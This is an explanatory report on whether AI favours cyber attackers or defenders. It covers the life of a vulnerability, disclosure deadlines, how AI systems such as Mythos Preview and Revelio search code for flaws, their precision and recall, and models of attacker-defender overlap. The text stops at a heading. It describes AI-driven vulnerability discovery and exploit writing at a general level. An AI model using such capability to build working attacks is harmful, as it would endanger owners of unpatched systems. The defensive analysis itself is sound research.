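# Does AI help cyber defence or cyber offence more? Finding, patching and exploiting software vulnerabilities

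## Software vulnerabilities and the steps from discovery to installed patch

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner did not permit. Large programs almost always contain some, and much of computer security consists of finding and removing them before intruders exploit them. Both defending programs and breaking into them have long depended on a small number of specialists. AI systems can now do parts of both jobs, including searching code for vulnerabilities, writing the changes that remove them (patches) and writing attacks that exploit them. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which side gains more. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing what happens between the day a flaw enters a program and the day the patch is installed on the last machine that runs it.

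### Vulnerability, exploit, patch

Many vulnerabilities come from a missing check. For example, a server, which is a program that answers requests from other computers over a network, might receive a message along with a number that is supposed to give the message's length. If the message is 5 characters long but the number is 500, a server that doesn't compare the stated length with the real one may set aside room for 500 characters, copy in the five and treat the whole block as the message. The other 495 places still hold whatever the server last kept there, perhaps part of another user's password. If the server's reply quotes the message back, it sends that data to the sender.

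Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was of this kind. So was MongoBleed, a flaw in the server program of the widely used database MongoDB that came to light in December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classed it as improper handling of a "length parameter inconsistency", according to SiliconANGLE's *US and Australian agencies warn MongoBleed vulnerability in MongoDB* (2025). Censys' *December 27 Advisory* explains that an outsider with no password could use it to read leftover memory on any server with a certain form of compression switched on, and that compression was on by default.

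An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect, such as reading secrets or taking control of the machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, here by adding the missing comparison. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that even a small patch can go wrong if it blocks the exploit without fixing the flaw. For example, a programmer who has seen an attack with the number 500 in it could make the server reject 500. This would stop that attack, but an attacker could then use 501.

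A vulnerability is called a zero-day while the people who maintain the program do not know about it or do not yet have a patch. The name means that they have had zero days to deal with it. Once the flaw is public and a patch exists, it is called an N-day for as long as some machines still run the old version. Those machines are as vulnerable as before, and many more people know where the flaw is.

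### The life of a vulnerability

| Step | Who does the defender's work | What an attacker can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced: a programmer makes the mistake | The programmer, and anyone who reviews the code | Little, unless the code is already public |
| Shipped: the flawed version goes out | Nobody in particular | Look for the flaw and use it as a zero-day |
| Found: someone on the defending side notices it | The finder, who may work for the maker or be an outsider | Use it, having perhaps found it years earlier |
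| Checked: is it real, how bad is it, is it new? | The finder, then the maintainer | Go on using it while the report waits its turn |
| Reported: the maintainer learns of it | The finder | Go on using it, or hear of it through a leak |
| Patched: a tested change exists | The maintainer | Read the change, if the project works in public |
| Released: users can get the new version | The maintainer, then any distributor | Compare old and new versions, and write an exploit |
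| Installed: the machine runs the new version | The system owner | Attack the machines that still lack it |

Suspected vulnerabilities, or candidate findings, often turn out not to be real, so checking them is a separate step, which security staff call triage. The most convincing evidence for a report is a proof of concept, a demonstration that triggers the flaw.

Some fixes must pass through a distributor before they reach users. A company that makes a chip may fix the software that drives it, but the companies that build the chip into their own products must then adopt the fix and distribute it. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". The full patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on a given machine, so it differs between owners even for the same flaw.

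MongoBleed is a good illustration, because MongoDB (2025) published a dated account. Its engineers detected the flaw on the evening of 12 December and spent the next two days validating it and testing a fix. By 18 December they had patched all of Atlas, the service in which MongoDB runs the database on its customers' behalf, which meant hundreds of thousands of installations. On 19 December the company published the flaw in the international catalogue, and on 23 December it posted the patch and instructions on its community forum. (The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MongoDB security advisory (AV25-862)* (2025) dates the company's first advisory to 15 December, when the Atlas work had only begun.)

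On 24 December a security firm published enough detail for others to build an attack, and on 25 December a technical lead at another software company put demonstration code online (Beazley Security, *Critical Information Disclosure Vulnerability in MongoDB (CVE-2025-14847)*). By 29 December American and Australian authorities were warning of attacks in progress.

Atlas customers were therefore safe before the catalogue entry appeared, without having to do anything. People who ran the same program on their own machines had six days between that entry and working attack code, or two days if they relied on the forum. They also had to pick the right patch. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a separate repaired version for each branch of the product still in use, including 5.0.32, 6.0.27 and 7.0.28. Owners of versions too old for support could expect no patch, according to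 Rapid7's *MongoBleed CVE-2025-14847*, and those who did patch still had to change any passwords that might have leaked beforehand.

### Coordinated disclosure

MongoDB's own staff found MongoBleed, so no outside report was needed. When an outsider finds a flaw, publishing it at once lets attackers learn of it before a patch exists. Telling only the maintainer removes the pressure to fix it, and some maintainers will then leave it unfixed for years. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and, depending on the policy, publishes it after a fix or after an agreed deadline, usually 90 days.

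Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes how the AI company, a large reporter of software flaws, discloses them. Anthropic first reports a flaw to the software's maintainer. If the maintainer does not answer, Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30. Once a patch is available, Anthropic waits 30 days, down from 45, before sharing full technical details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the whole disclosure window shrinks to seven days. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the ordinary disclosure deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest.

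Project Zero has moved in the same direction. Its 2021 policy gave software makers 90 days to release a patch and, if they met that deadline, withheld technical details for another 30 days so that users could install it (Willis, 2021). Project Zero abolished the extra 30 days in November 2026 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It now discloses the details 90 days after reporting a vulnerability, whether or not a patch exists. This deadline drops to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

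Both organisations cite AI to justify their policies. Anthropic says the 90-day custom was based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that a second party was unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and that neither is true any longer. If that is right, a long embargo protects users less than it used to. But the policies differ on the days after a patch is released. Anthropic stays silent for a period so that owners can install the patch, while Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so silence mainly gives owners a false sense of secrecy.

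Shorter deadlines have drawbacks too. Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden cut would make them handle its reports before more severe flaws reported by others, and that makers who thought they couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose a gradual schedule. Some flaws are in a communication standard rather than a single program, and nobody can repair them until the standard changes. Anthropic will negotiate the timing for these flaws case by case.

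### CVE numbers and KEV lists

When a flaw becomes public, it normally gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, an international list of disclosed vulnerabilities. MongoBleed, for example, is CVE-2025-14847. Some software makers, open-source projects and research groups are authorised to assign numbers for products within their scope. They can reserve a number before publishing anything under it, and an entry they later withdraw stays in the catalogue, marked as rejected. A CVE entry records that a flaw exists but is not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

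Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEV lists, record flaws that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit. CISA keeps one and the security company VulnCheck keeps another. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and owners can take a clear action, such as installing an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attempts on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept do not count. An entry is therefore good evidence that someone has tried to use the flaw in a real attack. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that nobody has, because a zero-day attack that goes unnoticed appears in neither list.

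CISA's list is also legally binding, but only on US federal civilian agencies, which must repair listed flaws by set dates. In June, CISA (2026) replaced *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the list, with one that bases urgency on whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much they gain by it. Deadlines have become tight. CISA listed MongoBleed on 29 December 2025 and gave agencies three weeks, until 19 January, to repair it. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on a Tuesday in October that agencies had until Thursday to patch flaws that attackers were exploiting in PHP, a programming language common on websites.

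### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is a term from military studies. In cybersecurity it means how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) instead compares each side's gains minus its costs, and argues that this comparison makes sense only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. Stealing data can be cheap, but Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. By Slayton's estimate, it delayed the programme by less than three months.

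*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a 2019 argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe that more spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker can use any that the defender misses. But a fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who spends enough can find them all.

A simple model gives the same shape. Suppose a program contains 100 vulnerabilities, each side finds any one of them with probability *p*, independently of the other, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. On average the attacker then holds 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws, which is 9 when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, 9 again at 0.9 and about 1 at 0.99. The model leaves out the possibility that both sides tend to find the same flaws, which would leave the attacker with fewer. Real programs also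 keep changing, as Murphy and Stone point out, and repairs sometimes introduce new flaws. Finally, the model assumes that a flaw is gone as soon as the defender finds it, but most owners of a MongoDB server still had the flaw at that point.

It helps, then, to split the defender's task in two. Coverage is the share of the vulnerabilities in a body of software that one side has found; for defenders, only those they have also fixed count. Timeliness is whether the owner installs a fix before an attacker uses an exploit for the same vulnerability. Doing well on one is no guarantee of the other:

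- Maintainers fix 95 of 100 flaws, but owners take two months to install the fixes and attackers need a week: good coverage, bad timeliness.
- Owners install every patch within a day, but the maintainers have found only 20 of the 100 flaws: good timeliness, bad coverage.

Finding and fixing more vulnerabilities can do harm for a while if users don't install the patches promptly, because each public fix shows attackers where to look. MongoDB's discovery of a flaw in its software probably made the last week of December more dangerous than the first for someone who ran the database at home or in a small office and was away over Christmas.

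### Why the same skill serves both sides

Finding a flaw takes the same understanding of a program whether the goal is to fix the flaw or exploit it. Defenders also write exploits to test patches. If an exploit worked before the patch and fails after it, that is evidence that the patch works, though CSET notes that it isn't proof, because a different attack might still succeed. Slayton likewise argues that one of the best ways to protect a system is to hire someone to break into it.

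With AI there is also a commercial reason. Companies train models to read and write code because customers pay for that, and Murphy and Stone observe that the ability carries over directly to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A developer probably could not sell the first ability and entirely withhold the second. Developers can restrict security-related requests, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that strict restrictions also hinder defenders, whose requests can look just like an attacker's. They think the balance between offence and defence depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, which research gets funded and what standards apply. A power company needs assurance that an AI tool is reliable before using it on its systems, whereas an attacker can try the tool without that assurance.

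Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on the defender, the software and the period considered. Murphy and Stone contrast large technology companies, which can rebuild their defences quickly, with the many organisations that patch late or not at all. They cite a British government finding that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The same flaw can exist in two versions of a program but be patched only in the one that is still maintained. A burst of discoveries may also leave owners worse off for months but better off for years. A more precise question is whether, for a given kind of owner, body of software and period, AI increases or reduces the number of flaws that attackers have the resources to exploit on unpatched machines.

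## How AI finds vulnerabilities and how much code it covers

Defenders can fix only the flaws they find. Before language models, they had three main ways to find them: people read code, static analysers scanned it for suspicious patterns, and fuzzers ran it on enormous numbers of malformed inputs. AI systems now do much of the reading and can also run the analysers and fuzzers.

### Code review, static analysis and fuzzing

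A reviewer reads source code looking for mistakes such as the missing length check behind Heartbleed. Review can catch any kind of flaw, including one that depends on what the program is supposed to do, but it is slow and few people are good at it. Timothée Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that nobody had searched most of the projects that AI systems are now examining.

A static analyser examines code without running it. It can, for example, flag every place where a program reads the tenth item of a list without first checking that the list has ten. But a large program has many such places, and most are harmless because a check elsewhere protects them. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of both irrelevant warnings and missed flaws. Charoenwet and colleagues found that at least 76% of the warnings inside vulnerable functions were unrelated to the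 vulnerability, and that five tools together missed 22% of the code changes that contributed to a vulnerability. Lipp and colleagues found that analysers missed between 47% and 80% of known flaws in C programs, depending on the scenario.

A fuzzer tests a program by running it on sample inputs with small random changes. It often tries hundreds or thousands of inputs a second and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. Testers usually add a sanitizer, a tool that raises an alarm as soon as the program touches memory it should not. Fuzzing gives few false alarms because each finding normally comes with an input that triggers it. Its main weakness is that somebody has to write a harness, a small program that passes inputs to a chosen part of the code, and the fuzzer never tests code that no harness reaches.

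Google's free service OSS-Fuzz fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. Maintainers supply the harnesses, and the service rebuilds and tests each project at least once a day, typically for about ten minutes. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second found one in 20%. The rate was below 5% by the 26th session and then settled at a median of about 2%, because fuzzers quickly find the old flaws they can reach and after that find mostly new ones.

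The share of a project's code that fuzzers reach varies greatly. OSS-Fuzz runs 93% of the code in the compression library bzip2 and about 60% of the code in Poppler, which displays PDF files on many Linux systems, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. For GStreamer, which plays media files on the GNOME desktop, the figure was about 19% after seven years in the service. GStreamer had two fuzzers, while OpenSSL had 139. A GitHub researcher who examined GStreamer in December 2024 found 29 new vulnerabilities. The researcher also found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library for an old document format that Linux document viewers install by default. OSS-Fuzz did not test DjVuLibre with those viewers.

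Coverage is even lower for recently changed code. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) measured how much of it OSS-Fuzz ran. The median was below 10% for projects in C, C++, Java and Rust, about 23% for Python and 30% for Go. This matters because recent changes introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzers found, according to research by Zhu and colleagues cited by Shirai and colleagues.

A fuzzer can also run a line of code without finding the flaw in it. GitHub gives the example of a web server that fails only when one field has the value 4,312. The fuzzer ran the relevant function 1,910 times without trying that value. Other flaws appear only with an input of more than two gigabytes or after hours of running, and fuzzers normally allow neither.

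Language models first helped find vulnerabilities by writing fuzzing harnesses. Google (2024) reported that AI-written harnesses had uncovered 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One, in OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades. Another was in a function that a human-written harness already tested. Some entrants in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, also used AI to assist fuzzers.

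### An AI search step by step

More recent systems read the code themselves. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners in April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. The search runs on a machine cut off from the internet and goes roughly as follows:

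1. The model rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5.
2. Separate copies of the model start with the highest-rated files, each concentrating on a different one, so that they do not all find the same flaw.
3. Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that a counter can grow larger than the space reserved for it.
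4. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging code if necessary.
5. If the test fails, the copy revises the hypothesis or drops it. It may finish by reporting that it found nothing.
6. If the test succeeds, the copy writes a report with a proof of concept and instructions for reproducing the flaw.
7. A fresh copy reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

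Hou and colleagues used an AI system to find a flaw in OpenEXR, a library for reading image files. For ten years, the library had failed to check that a certain entry in a file was long enough. A fuzzer would rarely trigger the flaw, because random changes rarely produce a file that passes several earlier checks and has one long entry followed by a very short one. A static analyser could flag the line, but it would also flag many harmless lines that looked the same. The AI system identified the missing check, worked out from the surrounding code what kind of file would expose it, then built that file and ran the library on it.

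Costs depend on the model and on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

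Hou and colleagues spent far less by dividing the work between two models. In their system, Revelio, a cheap model reads every file and suggests possible flaws, and a stronger one builds inputs to test the most promising suggestions. Revelio reports a flaw only if a sanitizer confirms it. On seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for five to eight years, it found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities for about $300, or $16 each. It took a median of 65 minutes per project.

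The hardest step is often building the input. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 60 tasks in real C and C++ programs. In each, the agent had to produce an input that made the program take a particular path, which a fuzzer had already reached. The best agent, using the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Max, succeeded in 55% of the tasks when it could check how close it was getting. Across seven models, agents with this feedback reached the right function in 75% of attempts, but met the condition for the right path in only 48% of those. Without feedback, the average success rate fell from 36% to 19%. The test included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it doesn't show the limit of what AI can do.

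The search also depends on being able to run the software and recognise a failure. A sanitizer makes memory errors easy to recognise. If a researcher cannot build the program, or the flaw causes no visible fault, the model can rely only on reading the code.

### The Firefox results

The clearest record of these searches on a large, well-tested program comes from Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time Anthropic's staff had checked and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports.

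Mozilla then built its own search on top of its fuzzing equipment, first with Opus 4.6 and later with Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, it had fixed some 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mozilla's breakdown of the April fixes is approximately this:

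| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's search | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods inside Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Of the 271 bugs in the first row, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla bases these ratings on the type of fault and usually does not try to build an exploit, so a high rating does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser with that bug alone. A real attack on Firefox normally has to combine several flaws. Still, some of the bugs had survived a great deal of testing. One was 20 years old, and another could be triggered by a very small test page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows.

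The model was only one cause of the jump. Mozilla had also spent months improving its search, and over 100 people contributed code to the fixes. The jump would not be obvious from the public catalogue, because Mozilla groups bugs that its own search finds under shared CVE numbers, three of which cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150.

### Big Sleep and other AI searches

Google's agent Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a project that gave language models the tools human vulnerability researchers use. According to Google Project Zero (2024), Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in the database engine SQLite in October 2024, and the developers fixed it the day they heard of it.

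Big Sleep later found another flaw in SQLite. The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that, according to Google, only attackers knew of the flaw and might exploit it. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw but could not identify it until Big Sleep found it, according to Techzine. The agent went on to find bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025, and in early 2026 Google built a new system around its Gemini models to search Chrome for vulnerabilities.

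Smaller organisations have also used AI to find vulnerabilities. An AI system from the start-up AISLE found all twelve of the new vulnerabilities that OpenSSL's maintainers announced in January 2026. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it also accounted for 13 of the 14 CVE numbers assigned to OpenSSL in 2025. Many vulnerabilities had evidently remained in OpenSSL even though it is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world.

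Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can also find new bugs. Shi and colleagues let five Chinese models search eleven programs for 12 hours each, starting from the inputs that 72 hours of fuzzing had produced. The models found 13 distinct bugs in six of the programs, but none in OpenSSL. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 found five, Kimi-K2.6 found four and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found two. Some models found the same bugs. The 13 bugs include hangs and wrong results as well as crashes, so some may be useless to an attacker.

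### Precision and recall

These counts show that AI finds many flaws, but not how many reports are wrong or how many flaws remain. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and low precision wastes maintainers' time. Recall is the share of a program's flaws that the tool finds. When recall is low, many flaws are left for attackers. For example, if a tool reports 40 flaws in a program that has 100, and 30 of the reports are correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 30%.

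Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the reports can be checked. It is very high when a sanitizer has confirmed each finding. Mozilla confirmed that all 112 reports from Opus 4.6 were real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues. Only 22 were vulnerabilities, so precision was either 100% or about 20%, depending on whether a harmless crash counts as a success. Precision is lower without such a check. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives when it searched its own products with several leading models, though the rate fell as the company taught the models about the environment they were searching.

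Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. Researchers can count how many known flaws a tool finds, but a model may have memorized published flaws from its training data. Shi and colleagues also point out that a test for one particular flaw gives no credit to an agent that finds a different real one. Researchers can also insert flaws themselves. *CWE-bench* (2026) does this in 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness, and gives the agent no hint of what is wrong. Researchers then know how many flaws were inserted, but these may be easier or harder to find than programmers' real mistakes.

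The most useful recall figures come from Hou and colleagues, who tested four systems on 100 projects, each with one known memory flaw:

| System | Flaws claimed | Flaws confirmed | Precision | Recall of the 100 known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) | 175 | 175 | 100% | 69% |
| Claude Code (mostly Opus 4.7) | 107 | 55 | 51% | 53% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 97 | 39 | 40% | 39% |
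| Sorcar (Opus 4.7) | 43 | 31 | 72% | 31% |

Revelio had the highest recall while using the cheapest models, so how a search is organised can matter more than which model runs it. Memory of published flaws probably does not explain the result, because Revelio also had the highest recall on ten flaws that became public after all the tested models were released. For comparison, the best of 13 fuzzers in another study found a third of the known flaws in a different set of programs.

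The 69% rate may be too high for software in general, because Hou and colleagues told each system which file contained the flaw, and the known flaws came from OSS-Fuzz's records, so all were of a kind that fuzzers can find. Revelio also found 106 flaws that weren't already known. If those were 69% of the unknown flaws in the files, the files contained about 254 flaws altogether and Revelio missed about 79. If the unknown flaws were harder to find, it missed more.

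### Did Mythos Preview find most of the severe flaws?

Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods such as fuzzing, found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. Chauvin argues that severe flaws are usually easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines with security in mind, but that until recently hardly anyone did. If the estimate is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code, and defenders could come close to full coverage.

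Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which Chauvin co-wrote, reviews the public evidence but does not establish the figure. Across 21 notable organisations, new high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so much of the rise may have come from more searching. By June, the best models had already largely mastered every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. It found that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false positives and better judgement of severity.

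AISLE goes further and says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* argues that sceptics who rely on this result are overreaching. Carlini and colleagues compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview more directly, giving each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused the mildest type of crash 150 to 175 times and the next mildest about 100 times, while Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of these two types. Mythos Preview clearly did better with the same number of runs, though not necessarily for the same money.

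Later results for the same family of models lend Chauvin some support. In Anthropic's tests on OSS-Fuzz projects, Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and its successor Mythos 5 80%. The small gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could mean that the easy flaws are running out, but the test counts one crash as success, however many other flaws the program has. In the curl project, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability after other AI tools had searched the code. That could mean either that few flaws were left or that the tools all overlook the same ones.

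An AI search can cover a lot of code and still miss most of the serious flaws in it, as may have happened with Firefox. The Opus 4.6 search covered thousands of files and found 14 high-severity flaws. Mythos Preview then found 180 more that Mozilla fixed in April. If most of those were already in the code during the first search, that search found only about 7% of the combined total, and nobody could have known from its results how much it had missed. The second search was also much larger, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the models differ. Mozilla says it has not yet found every hidden bug and that its scanning still concentrates on selected parts of the code.

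Chauvin's range is therefore plausible for memory flaws in files the model examined closely. There is no good evidence that recall is that high for whole programs or for severe flaws of every kind.

### Flaws that AI still tends to miss

Chauvin makes an exception for three kinds of flaw: use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released; race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order; and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. The first two are hard to see in any one piece of code because they depend on the order of events in different places. None of Revelio's 19 new vulnerabilities was a use-after-free error. But AI can find such errors. The first flaw that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox was one, and the bugs Mozilla published from its AI search include several more, as well as race conditions. Mozilla's system could run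 the browser and test suspected flaws, which probably made a large difference.

Flaws in business logic, the rules a program is meant to enforce, are harder to check. If an online shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice, the program does not crash, a sanitizer reports no error, and each line may do exactly what its programmer intended. Recognising the flaw requires knowing that customers are entitled to only one refund. Hou and colleagues excluded such flaws because no reliable automatic test exists for them, and CSET notes that some appear only when one application interacts with another.

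*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests AI agents on 132 recent flaws of this type. It removes names and other clues that might help a model recognise the software, and counts an attack as successful only if it breaks the intended rule. In October 2026, it still found a gap between recalling such flaws and reliably discovering them.

In a cryptographic protocol, the mistake may be in the design itself. Two programs can follow the standard perfectly and still reveal a secret, so comparing the code with the standard would not find the mistake. Chauvin is less sure how much is left to find here than for any of the other exceptions.

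## Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix hinders only attackers who already know of the flaw or would have found it later. The benefit of a defender's search therefore depends both on how many flaws the defender fixes and on how many of those flaws attackers have found or would find.

### The overlap model

The simple model in the first section gave both sides the same skill, but it also works for unequal sides. Suppose a body of software contains *N* flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders find and fix a share *d*. If the searches are independent, defenders are no likelier to find a flaw that attackers know of than any other flaw. Attackers then have *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws. With 1,000 flaws and equal shares, the results are:

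| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Of those, defenders fix | Still usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 80% | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 99% | 990 | 980 | about 10 |

In the first row, defenders fix 50 flaws, but attackers knew of only 2.5 of them, so defenders must fix 20 flaws to take one away from attackers. When each side finds 80% of the flaws, that number falls to 1.25. A tool that improves both sides equally therefore helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. However, if both sides start at 5%, both must find more than 95% before attackers have fewer usable flaws than they started with.

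Defenders do better if they search harder than attackers. If they always find twice the share of flaws that attackers find, the number of usable flaws peaks at 125 when attackers find a quarter of all flaws, then falls to zero when attackers find half.

Real searches are rarely independent. Suppose half of the 1,000 flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each side finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each side still finds 500 flaws, but attackers have only 90 that defenders missed, instead of the 250 they would have if the searches were independent, because both sides have found most of the easy flaws. If instead defenders find 90% of the flaws in one half of the code and 10% in the other, while attackers do the reverse, attackers have 410 that defenders missed.

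An attacker who wants to break into one organisation doesn't need hundreds of flaws. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows. If one flaw in ten is enough for a break-in, there is about a 65% chance that ten leftover flaws include at least one that is enough, and with 47 leftover flaws the chance is above 99%. An increase from 47 leftover flaws to 250 therefore changes little for an attacker with a single target. It matters more to attackers who want to break into many different products, or who lose a flaw whenever someone notices them using it.

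### Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling argument

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that this pattern applies to more than software. In its model of cyberattacks, one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the defender is everyone with an interest in patching the software. If a system has ten flaws and an attacker wants one zero-day on average, the attacker needs 1.1 units of effort when defenders have spent one unit, 2 when they have spent five, and 10 when they have spent nine. The attacker therefore needs slightly more effort than the defenders in the first and last cases, but less than half as much in the middle one.

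Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion gives a similar result. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line, and the attacker can concentrate its troops on one. A defender with enough troops can fill every gap. The pattern depends on the defender being able to reach that level of coverage. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever fire enough missiles to block every path an incoming missile might take, so they expect more missiles on both sides to keep helping the attacker.

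The cyber model makes three simplifying assumptions:

- **The two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated.** The authors find that correlation would favour defenders. They suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than people do, which could offset the attackers' early gains.
- **No new flaws appear during the period.** If programmers add flaws faster than defenders remove them, defenders never reach the favourable end of the range.
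- **Discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left.** Fuzzing has not worked like this: in OSS-Fuzz, the rate of new finds fell steeply after the first sessions. The last few per cent of flaws may be very expensive to find, and defenders need most of them.

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the basic pattern holds when they allow for correlation and diminishing returns. But their model has only one round, so it leaves out attacks that happen before the defender finds the flaw. Like the simple model, it leaves out the time owners take to install patches.

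### The debate over sparse and dense vulnerabilities

In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether defenders gained much by searching for flaws. As Garfinkel and Dafoe summarise his argument, attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches hardly reduce the supply of flaws that attackers can use. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the argument is correct when both sides find few of the flaws but wrong when they find most of them.

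How hard it is to find most vulnerabilities depends partly on how many there are. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, describes two positions. Schneier thinks vulnerabilities are plentiful, so two searchers rarely find the same one. Dan Geer, another security expert, thinks they are sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them. One estimate for the operating system OpenBSD was at most one reported vulnerability in about 30,000 lines of code. That estimate counts only reported flaws, so it doesn't show whether vulnerabilities are plentiful or sparse.

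A low rate of overlap is also inconclusive. Ablon and Bogart point out that it could mean either that flaws are numerous or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are few but hard to find, a much better AI search tool could soon find them all, but if they are numerous, defenders would have to find and fix an enormous number before attackers ran short.

### How often people found the same flaw

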